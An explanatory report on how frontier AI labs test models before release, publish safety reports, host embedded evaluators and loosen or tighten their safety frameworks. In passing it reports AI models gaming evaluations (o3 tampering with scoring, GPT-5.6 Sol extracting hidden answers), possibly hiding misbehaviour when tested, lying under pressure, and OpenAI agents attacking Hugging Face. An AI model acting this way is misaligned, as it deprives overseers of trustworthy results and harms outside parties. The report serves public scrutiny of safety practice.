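OpenAI has almost certainly cut the time it spends testing a model before release. It spent about six months testing GPT-4 in 2023, but a week on the main danger tests for GPT-4o in 2024. Some testers had less than a week with o3 in 2025. There is too little public information on Anthropic and Google to show a trend.

It is less clear that the tests have become shallower. By early 2025 OpenAI seems to have stopped running one of its most demanding tests on new models. But METR has since had more access to OpenAI's models and to information about how the company uses them internally.

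### OpenAI's testing from GPT-4 to o3

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, its written rules on which dangerous abilities trigger which protections. The Washington Post, in an article reprinted in the Sun Journal, reported that testers compressed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from staff. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, three sources told the Post that safety staff felt pressure to meet a launch date the leadership had already set, and that OpenAI had invited employees to the launch party before testing began.

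OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Futurism's *We basically failed at the process* reports that an anonymous member of the Preparedness team thought there had been enough time. The outside evaluators METR and Apollo Research worked on the model only after OpenAI had released its text version, according to the passage quoted in *GPT-4o system card*.

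The Financial Times reported on 11 April 2025, days before OpenAI released o3, that staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to evaluate new models. Its sources, eight people familiar with the matter, also said the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester called this "reckless", City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported.

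The sources also complained about what OpenAI tested. The company had committed to fine-tuning tests, in which testers train a model further on data from a specialist field, such as biology, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. These tests need custom datasets and outside experts, and OpenAI had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* noted that the safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model.

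Testers had also evaluated checkpoints, versions of a model saved while its developers are still improving it. A former technical employee called this bad practice because OpenAI then released a model that nobody had tested in its final form.

OpenAI answered each complaint. It said automated tests had made the work more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. It also said that no standard requires fine-tuning tests and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. OpenAI could easily prove the last point by rerunning a sample of the tests on the released model and publishing both sets of scores.

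OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini confirms that METR evaluated earlier checkpoints, but says its work "spanned 15 days", longer than the Financial Times' sources described. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before release was more than two weeks. It did not choose the next option, more than three weeks. METR was therefore probably among the evaluators with the most time, and others may well have had only days.

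| Model | Testing time before release | Outside testers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | About six months | Independent evaluators, on early checkpoints | The Decoder; OpenAI |
| GPT-4o (2024) | One week for the main danger tests | METR and Apollo, after the text version's release | The Decoder; *GPT-4o system card* |
| Claude 3.7 (2025) | Unclear | METR | METR |
| o3 (2025) | Under a week for some; 15 days for METR | METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs, US and UK government institutes | City AM; OpenAI |
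| GPT-5 (2025) | Unclear | METR and others | METR; OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Not stated in METR's report | METR and Apollo | METR; Apollo Research |

The table suggests that most of the fall in testing time had happened by May 2024, and it doesn't show a further fall after that. The periods aren't directly comparable, because the six months cover all the testing of GPT-4, the week covers one set of tests on GPT-4o, and the figures for o3 are the time given to particular testers. Even so, METR's 15 days are about a twelfth of six months.

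There is less on record about the other labs. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists eight reports from September 2024 to November 2025 written in partnership with developers, all on OpenAI or Anthropic models. The report dates don't show when METR had access to the models. METR's report on Claude 3.7, for example, came out in April 2025, more than five weeks after Anthropic released the model. Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute only after release.

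xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside tests for dangerous abilities before its release. Zhipu AI, a Chinese lab, reported giving an evaluator more than three weeks, which is longer than OpenAI did, but it declined to name its evaluators, so nobody can check.

### Days, staff hours, compute and access

"Testing time" combines at least four separate things: the calendar days before launch, the hours people spend on the tests, the compute each test uses, and how much of the model and the company the testers can see. A lab could reduce the number of days before launch while increasing the other three.

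A lab would struggle to make up for lost testing days with staff alone. If ten people test a model for six months, they do 260 person-weeks of work. Doing the same work in one week would take 260 people, more than the roughly 200 safety staff OpenAI reportedly had in 2026. The Financial Times' sources said that resources had fallen along with testing time, so OpenAI apparently didn't try to compensate by adding staff.

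Compute matters most when testing for rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its attempts, testers need about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. METR found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its attempts, so 300 attempts would usually have been enough to catch it. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000. With enough chips, a lab can run those attempts in parallel in a short time, so the number of days hardly matters.

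Outside evaluators may not be able to run that many. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that these evaluators had higher usage limits than paying customers but still faced caps. Evaluators also need to choose the right tasks. When asked to speed up a computation on a chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. Testers who left that task out would have thought the model much less prone to cheating.

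Access has clearly improved, at least METR's access to OpenAI's models. For o3, OpenAI shared some of its own test results with METR, and it said in the survey that evaluators could use a version not trained to refuse harmful requests. It didn't offer them fine-tuning or access to the model's internals.

For GPT-5, METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the test results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) called this "a big step forward".

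For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning text and information about incidents inside the company. But OpenAI also had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight (METR, 2026).

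### Can automation make up for the lost days?

OpenAI's defence is plausible for tests that a computer can repeat. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, AI review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. People would have needed far longer to read the same material.

The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation shows where automation stops helping. When METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

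The tasks could run without much human help, but METR's staff had to interpret the results. They concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. They still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement, relying partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. With more time, METR might have replaced the tasks that were easiest to cheat on.

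AI reviewers also make mistakes that people need time to catch. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They had two days on site at first and six in all, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these details come from the investigators.

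Automation doesn't explain the missing fine-tuning tests either. If it had reduced the work of routine tests, OpenAI should have had more staff time for the difficult ones. OpenAI could reply that automation saves little work on fine-tuning tests because they rely on experts and custom data, but that would be a reason to give those tests more days.

Continuous testing is a better defence of short pre-release testing periods, since release dates don't show the tests a lab runs during training. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. Labs could settle whether testing has shrunk by publishing the date each kind of test started, the version tested, the number of attempts and the staff hours. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a short gap before launch followed months of testing or very little.

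### Dangers that take time to find

Some tests can't go faster however many chips a lab has. To find out whether a chatbot helps novices do laboratory biology, researchers have to recruit people and wait for their cells to grow, which grading the results with an AI system doesn't speed up. People who try to get around a model's safeguards also learn from each other's failures, so later attempts may succeed because of earlier ones.

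Another reason problems between agents are hard to test for is that testers can't automate a check for a problem they can't yet describe. Greenblatt wrote after the Hugging Face investigation that researchers lacked good ways to understand what AI systems are doing when many of them work together.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. It would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it. To find out whether a model was hiding misbehaviour, testers would have to compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real work, which takes months of records and access to the company's systems.

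More frequent releases make long testing periods harder. METR published six reports on OpenAI models between 12 September 2024 and 19 November 2025, about one every 12 weeks. If OpenAI had tested each of those models for six months, it would have had about two in testing at any time, and would have needed either twice as many testers as for one model or fewer releases.

A lab that releases models often can reasonably argue that each minor update is a small step, so earlier test results still mostly apply. But small steps add up, so somebody has to repeat the full set of tests from time to time. OpenAI's reliance on an old fine-tuned result for GPT-4o suggests that it wasn't doing so in early 2025.

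### Testing before internal use

Testing just before release also comes too late for some dangers. Labs use their newest models internally before releasing them, often to write code or run experiments with access to the company's own systems. A model that acts against its developers could do damage at that stage.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo had an interest in the paper's conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument about timing is right, since a test can't prevent something that happened before it.

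OpenAI's framework includes safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use, but it isn't clear that the company has always applied them. In February 2026, safety experts told Fortune that OpenAI had failed to apply them to GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the framework didn't require them in that case. Fortune reported similar doubts in July, after the Hugging Face attack.

Outside evaluators have begun to test labs' internal models on their own schedule. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating labs shared their most capable internal models and information on how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a lab is about to release a model. But the labs approved which non-public information METR could disclose, so the published report contains less than METR saw.

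A useful measure would be the number of days from the end of dangerous-capability testing to a model's first wide internal use. The number is negative if staff start using the model widely before testing ends, however long the lab then waits to sell it.

### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. By the end of November, Anthropic had largely kept its promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI had signed agreements for much more limited access.

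| Evaluator | Lab | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Six staff with near-employee access |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage; Anthropic pays |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against developers | Six people for four months |
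| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Broader monitoring work only agreed in outline |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had started work. Its six members have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or, in general, model architecture. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction. Days earlier, Reuters had reported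 that both labs wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published.

The first large result came three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the key evidence. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only the narrow categories it had announced. METR could still list what was missing and say how much its findings depended on it.

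Anthropic's other arrangements are weaker. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reviews one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, though a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out.

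OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. METR will choose its own priorities within one training run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can't publish results about it, which removes much of the benefit of testing before release, but they will give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board.

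Critics objected most to the limits on talking to staff. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find what they are missing.

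OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Mowshowitz worried that OpenAI had tied the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

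The new agreements still allow much more outside work than before. Six Apollo staff working for four months would put in about 500 working days, compared with at most 18 on site for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. But those days will be less useful if employees are afraid to talk to the evaluators. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, wrote that former colleagues worried the company would search their phones for messages to outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed his account.

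## Are safety reports published on time, and do they say enough?

Frontier labs publish a safety report for most of their major models, but in 2024 and 2025 several reports came weeks or months after the model, and OpenAI decided not to write one for GPT-4.1. Delays seem to have shortened since August 2025, probably in part because of new laws. The content of the reports is now the bigger problem, because they usually give test scores but seldom enough detail for an outsider to check how the lab got them.

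### What the labs promised

In July 2023 Google, OpenAI, Meta and several other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the sixth, they agreed to publish a report for every significant new model they released to the public. Each report should include the company's safety tests, important limits on the model's performance, its effects on problems such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Companies could withhold results on dangerous abilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

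The commitment sets no deadline for publication. The document's introduction suggests one, because it treats publishing test results as part of making sure products are safe before their public release, but a lab could fairly reply that the introduction isn't part of the commitment.

The commitment also covers only models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It does not require a report on a model slightly weaker than a rival's, even if that model is the lab's best and millions of people use it.

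The G7 countries' code of conduct followed in October 2023, with a similar promise to report models' capabilities and limits. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included xAI, which had not publicly agreed to the White House commitments. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats the promise to report publicly on capabilities and limits. The companies also promised to be open about how they assess and manage risk, unless this increased the danger or gave away too much commercial information, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks.

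The Seoul text covers more models because it defines frontier AI as systems that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced models, so a close second is covered. But it doesn't set a deadline for model reports either, and a company can keep the promise to disclose outside involvement by saying there was none.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, and advertised the model as ahead of its rivals on common benchmarks. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). A week later Google had still not published one.

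Google's main defence was that the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini product, told TechCrunch on 3 April that Google gave such models a limited release to collect feedback, and would publish a model card when the model went into full production. She said Google had already run the safety tests. But TIME reported that only days earlier Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

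Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April 2025, 22 days after releasing the model. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, counted six pages, while TIME counted eight. Only a short part covered safety tests. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate" and that a fuller technical report would follow.

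On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added a 17-page document with results from specific tests. Google concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. The document mentioned outside testers without naming them. A longer report seems to have appeared in late June.

On 29 August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the activist group PauseAI UK. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Nolan (2025) reports that the lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers and say when they tested. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI", the UK AI Security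 Institute.

Google then told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after 25 March. It named three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

Google did not break the wording of its promises on timing, because neither the White House commitment nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for reports. But the White House commitment was meant to help users understand the limits of the systems they use, and a report published three weeks after release fails to do that for people who used the model in the meantime.

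The case against Google is stronger on outside testing. Google had agreed to explain how outsiders were involved, but it didn't answer Fortune's direct questions in April and left the outside testers' names out of its 28 April document. It published them five months after the model's release.

The Seoul text doesn't clearly require a lab to give the UK institute access before release. Under it, companies should consider outside results "as appropriate", and Google's home government is the American one. However, Google had given the institute earlier Gemini models to test. Google's August statement was also misleading because it described the institute's checks as part of the development process, which most readers would take to mean that they happened before release.

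A model can stay experimental throughout its life and never get a model card. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's list of its own reports, has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, Google released it "as an experimental model only". Under the lawmakers' definition of deployment, such a model would need a card.

Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, suggested that Google might not have finished testing, or might have had a policy of holding back results until a model's full release. Doshi's statement fits the second explanation. If she was right, the delay shows that Google gave disclosure little priority, since a company that can train a leading model can afford to write up tests it has already run. The delay is much weaker evidence of how much Google spent on testing.

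### Deep research, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and published the system card on 8 August, 87 days later. In February 2025 it released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, and published a safety report 22 days later. OpenAI said it had tested the tool rigorously before launch, according to TIME.

OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it released on 14 April 2025. A spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch story that AllSides (2025) excerpted. OpenAI explained that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

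This is a good defence under the White House text, which compares a new model only with models already released. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already out when OpenAI released GPT-4.1, and Google said it led the benchmarks. The text would cover GPT-4.1 only if it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro overall, and OpenAI didn't claim that it did. o3 shouldn't count in the comparison because OpenAI released it two days after GPT-4.1.

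The defence also shows how weak the promise was. OpenAI marketed GPT-4.1 as better than GPT-4o, which had shown some risks in safety tests, though not enough for OpenAI to withhold it. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1's risks were high enough to withhold it. When CyberScoop asked about this for *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, OpenAI pointed to its safety framework, which focuses on deployments that could plausibly reach a new danger threshold. OpenAI may well have been right that GPT-4.1 could not, but it published no evidence for that judgment.

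Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained more narrowly that OpenAI should have been clearer about dropping a commitment on testing fine-tuned models. He accepted that people could disagree about whether labs need to run these tests, and thought it better to drop a commitment than to ignore it.

SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, ran its own comparison of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, using over 1,000 simulated cases on a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security rules. With the same instructions, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off-topic and allow misuse. SplxAI got better results from GPT-4.1 after spending four to five hours writing new instructions based on OpenAI's advice, so part of the gap came from the old instructions. The test didn't measure severe dangers such as help with weapons, but it suggests that businesses would have found a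 safety report on GPT-4.1 useful even though the model wasn't at the frontier.

Meta published a model card for Llama 4 in April 2025, but Kahn and Nolan found it about as short and lacking in detail as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report. Willison (2025) noted the missing model card on 10 July, and xAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether one existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of a report "reckless". He works for a competitor, but he also asked a reasonable question, which was whether the tests had shown that Grok 4 needed extra safeguards.

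xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, about six weeks after the release, suggests that they had. On a test of whether a model can solve practical problems in a virology lab, Grok 4 scored 60% through xAI's interface for businesses and 71% in the consumer version. Human experts scored 22.1%. On a test of finding mistakes in biology protocols it scored 47% and 44%, against 38.4% for experts. xAI called biology its area of highest concern and said it had added filters against biological and chemical weapons.

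The card doesn't give the date xAI added those filters. It describes the versions available to customers in August, so readers can't tell whether the July version had the same protection. The delay at xAI was therefore probably more serious than Google's. For six weeks before xAI published any results, the public had access to a model that beat virologists at troubleshooting their own work.

TIME wrote on 29 August that xAI had still not released a report, but xAI's model card is dated 20 August. Either TIME missed the card or xAI posted it after that date. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* called the card the company's first.

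The card also cites third-party testing, which found that Grok 4 was worse than a human professional at carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish. Since xAI has said it commissioned no such tests before release, this testing may have taken place after launch.

### Have the delays become shorter?

The table compares release dates with the date of the first safety report. A dash means that neither press coverage nor the lab's own list of reports gives the information.

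| Model | Released | First report | Pages | Dangerous-capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Same day | 60 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 87 days later | – | Yes |
| Deep research | February 2025 | 22 days later | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 22 days later | 6 or 8, then 17 | Briefly; in detail after 34 days |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Within days | About 6 | Little detail |
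| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | None | No |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Within a day | – | Yes |
| Grok 4 | By 10 July 2025 | About six weeks later | 7 | Biology, chemistry and hacking |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Same day | – | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Same day | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Same day | – | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | Within 13 days | – | – |

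All the long delays fall between May 2024 and August 2025. Later reports seem to have come out with the models or soon after. There is less evidence for the later period, though, because journalists write about missing reports but rarely about those published on time. For the same reason, the models in the table are not a fair sample of all releases.

Google's list gives the date of each model card's latest update. It dates the Gemini 2.5 Pro card 27 June 2025, which would suggest a 94-day delay, but the first version came out in April. The dates do show the latest that a card could have first appeared. The Gemini 3 Pro card was out by 18 November 2025, the day the model launched, and the Gemini 4 Argon card was out within 13 days of Google announcing the model.

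Google also seems to write more cards than it did. Its list has 16 cards for Gemini models dated 2026 and 10 dated 2025. In April 2025 it said it would release a full safety report "once per model family", and Bankston worried that it might stop publishing separate test results for specialised versions. It has since published separate cards for versions that operate a computer, reason for longer or generate images. These cards may be much shorter than the full report, so his worry could still be justified.

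xAI now publishes cards too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April 2026 and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, and harmful manipulation. That is broader than the Grok 4 card, for which xAI ran no radiological or nuclear tests. It had argued that governments restrict the relevant information and materials, so AI models were unlikely to help much.

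Anthropic doesn't appear in Fortune's or TIME's lists of late reports, which suggests it had the best record in 2025. But reporters may have paid less attention to it.

### What the reports leave out

Page count is a poor guide to how much information a report contains. The Grok 4 card was seven pages, about as short as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it gave scores for biology, chemistry, hacking, persuasion and dishonesty, some with human results for comparison. xAI also turned off the safeguards when it measured dangerous abilities, which is the right way to find out what a determined attacker could get from the model.

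The Grok 4 card is weaker at explaining what its scores mean. In one test xAI put the model under pressure to lie, and it contradicted its own beliefs on 43% of the questions. xAI nevertheless concludes that Grok 4 poses a low risk of loss of control. The card doesn't explain what score would have changed that conclusion, or how xAI got from this result to its decision to release the model.

Labs also need to state which version of the model they tested, as the dispute over OpenAI's checkpoints showed. xAI's card for Grok 4.5 states that the results come from the final deployed version unless otherwise noted. Every lab could include a sentence like this.

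The most systematic evidence on what companies disclose comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an academic project that scores them on 100 indicators of openness. It found that companies generally disclose tests of their models' abilities and risks but reveal little about their methods, often too little for anyone to repeat the tests. Only some let outsiders assess their models before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, and a model that saw the questions during training may score well only because it remembers the answers.

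### The Transparency Index

The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. About a third concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another third concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and the rest concern how people use it and what effects that has. The project has published three editions.

| Edition | Average score | Companies | Source of information | Indicators |
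|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 10 | Public information the project collected | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 58 | 14 | Reports the companies submitted | Original 100 |
| December 2025 | 41 | 13 | Reports from seven companies; the project gathered the rest | Revised 100 |

These averages rose sharply in 2024 and then lost most of the gain, partly because the method changed and not only because labs became more or less open. In 2024 the project asked companies for reports, which could include information they had never published. On average, companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the 21-point rise.

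According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project rewrote its indicators for the 2025 edition and raised the standard for several of them, so that a disclosure had to be useful to count. A company that published the same information as for the previous edition could therefore have lost points.

In 2025 the project also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point fall, although the 2024 average also includes companies that the project later dropped.

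Comparing each company's scores over time avoids that problem, but the indicators also changed. Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29, which was half of Meta's score. The new indicators can't easily explain why Meta lost almost six times as much as Anthropic, so Meta very probably became less open. OpenAI probably did too. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and took the last two places in 2025.

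The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report to the project also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic did not agree to submit one in 2025, but it still disclosed more than OpenAI. Wan and colleagues found only two indicators on which OpenAI did better, one about rewards for people who report AI flaws and one about how long it keeps users' data.

The index measures safety resourcing only indirectly. Companies can score well by describing their energy use or data suppliers, and can lose points without any change in their safety work. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but it doesn't build the most capable models. The index does show that training compute is among the subjects on which companies disclose least. Model reports also don't show how a lab divides its chips.

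### Which promises are now law?

Until 2025, a lab that published a safety report late broke at most a voluntary promise. In Britain, Peter Kyle said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. He became technology minister, but by February 2025 the government had delayed its plans for regulation. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, said "voluntary commitments are just not working".

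California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they deploy it. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. The act turns the core of the Seoul promises into law and adds a deadline, which they lacked. It leaves out some of what the labs promised in 2023, such as reporting on a model's effects on fairness and bias.

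The act would affect several of the disputes of 2025. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a lab couldn't avoid a report by pointing to a stronger model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. Whether GPT-4.1 would be covered depends on its training compute, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed. The defence that a release was experimental is harder to judge, because the act exempts access that a developer gives mainly to develop or evaluate a model. That exemption might protect a small trial, but it seems unlikely to cover a release to hundreds of millions of free users.

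The European Union's AI Act began imposing duties on providers of general-purpose AI models in August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of their training data, and providers of the most powerful models must also test them and reduce serious risks. Most of the safety information goes to regulators, so the public may not see what the EU learns about a lab's testing. Companies can show that they comply by following an accompanying code of practice. Those that signed it scored slightly higher on the Transparency Index than other companies, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

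These laws make it harder to treat reports from 2026 as evidence of commitment. xAI (2025) states that its December safety framework complies with the California act. The Grok 4 card, xAI's first, appeared less than three weeks after the EU's duties began and mentions that the model is available to customers in the EU. This doesn't prove that xAI wrote the card because of the law, but the timing fits that explanation at least as well as a change in the company's attitude.

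The White House text says companies intended to keep their 2023 promises only until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The labs could therefore also argue that the promises have expired, but a state law that leaves out bias and other societal effects would be a weak basis for that argument.

To find out which labs still disclose by choice, an outsider would have to look for disclosures the law doesn't require, such as full test methods, uncut reports from outside evaluators, or cards for models below California's threshold. A safety report that comes out on launch day but contains only the required summaries shows that the lab complied with the law, but reveals little about how much it spends on safety.

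## Have the labs' written safety rules become stricter or looser?

The labs' safety frameworks, which set out the protections each dangerous ability requires, have become looser about whether a lab must stop when a protection isn't ready, the rule that matters most for spending. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause in that situation, but since February 2026 it has promised to delay only in circumstances that depend on its rivals. OpenAI has had an exception for rivals' behaviour since April 2025. Other rules have become stricter, especially those on reporting risks and on models used only internally.

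### How a written rule becomes a cost

The frameworks that METR compared in 2025 all set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new protections. A threshold constrains a lab only if the lab also has a test that shows whether a model has crossed it, a set of required protections, and a rule on what the lab must stop doing if the protections are missing.

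Until February 2026, Anthropic's rule on chemical and biological weapons had all four parts. The threshold was, roughly, a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use such a weapon. The tests ranged from quick checks of the model's knowledge to a hands-on trial in a biology lab. The protections included classifiers (separate AI models that scan requests and answers for dangerous content) and security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had promised not to train or release models above the threshold without these protections.

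The stop rule gives a lab the strongest reason to spend money on safety. Suppose a safeguard would take 20 engineers three months to build, and the model would earn $100 million a month. If the stop rule blocks release until the safeguard is ready, finishing a month early is worth $100 million, so managers have a good reason to assign 40 engineers. Without the rule, the safeguard is one of many projects that need the same 20 engineers.

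### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written soon after the first version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect". Anthropic would stop training larger models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't comply with the safety procedures for the next level. Version 2.2 of the policy (2025) still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

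The table compares Anthropic (2023), the first version, with version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Clause | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | For example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | The most severe harms, such as existential threats |
| Thresholds | AI Safety Levels, with the higher ones mostly undefined | Four: known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research |
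| Tests | Prespecified tests every three months | A Risk Report every three to six months |
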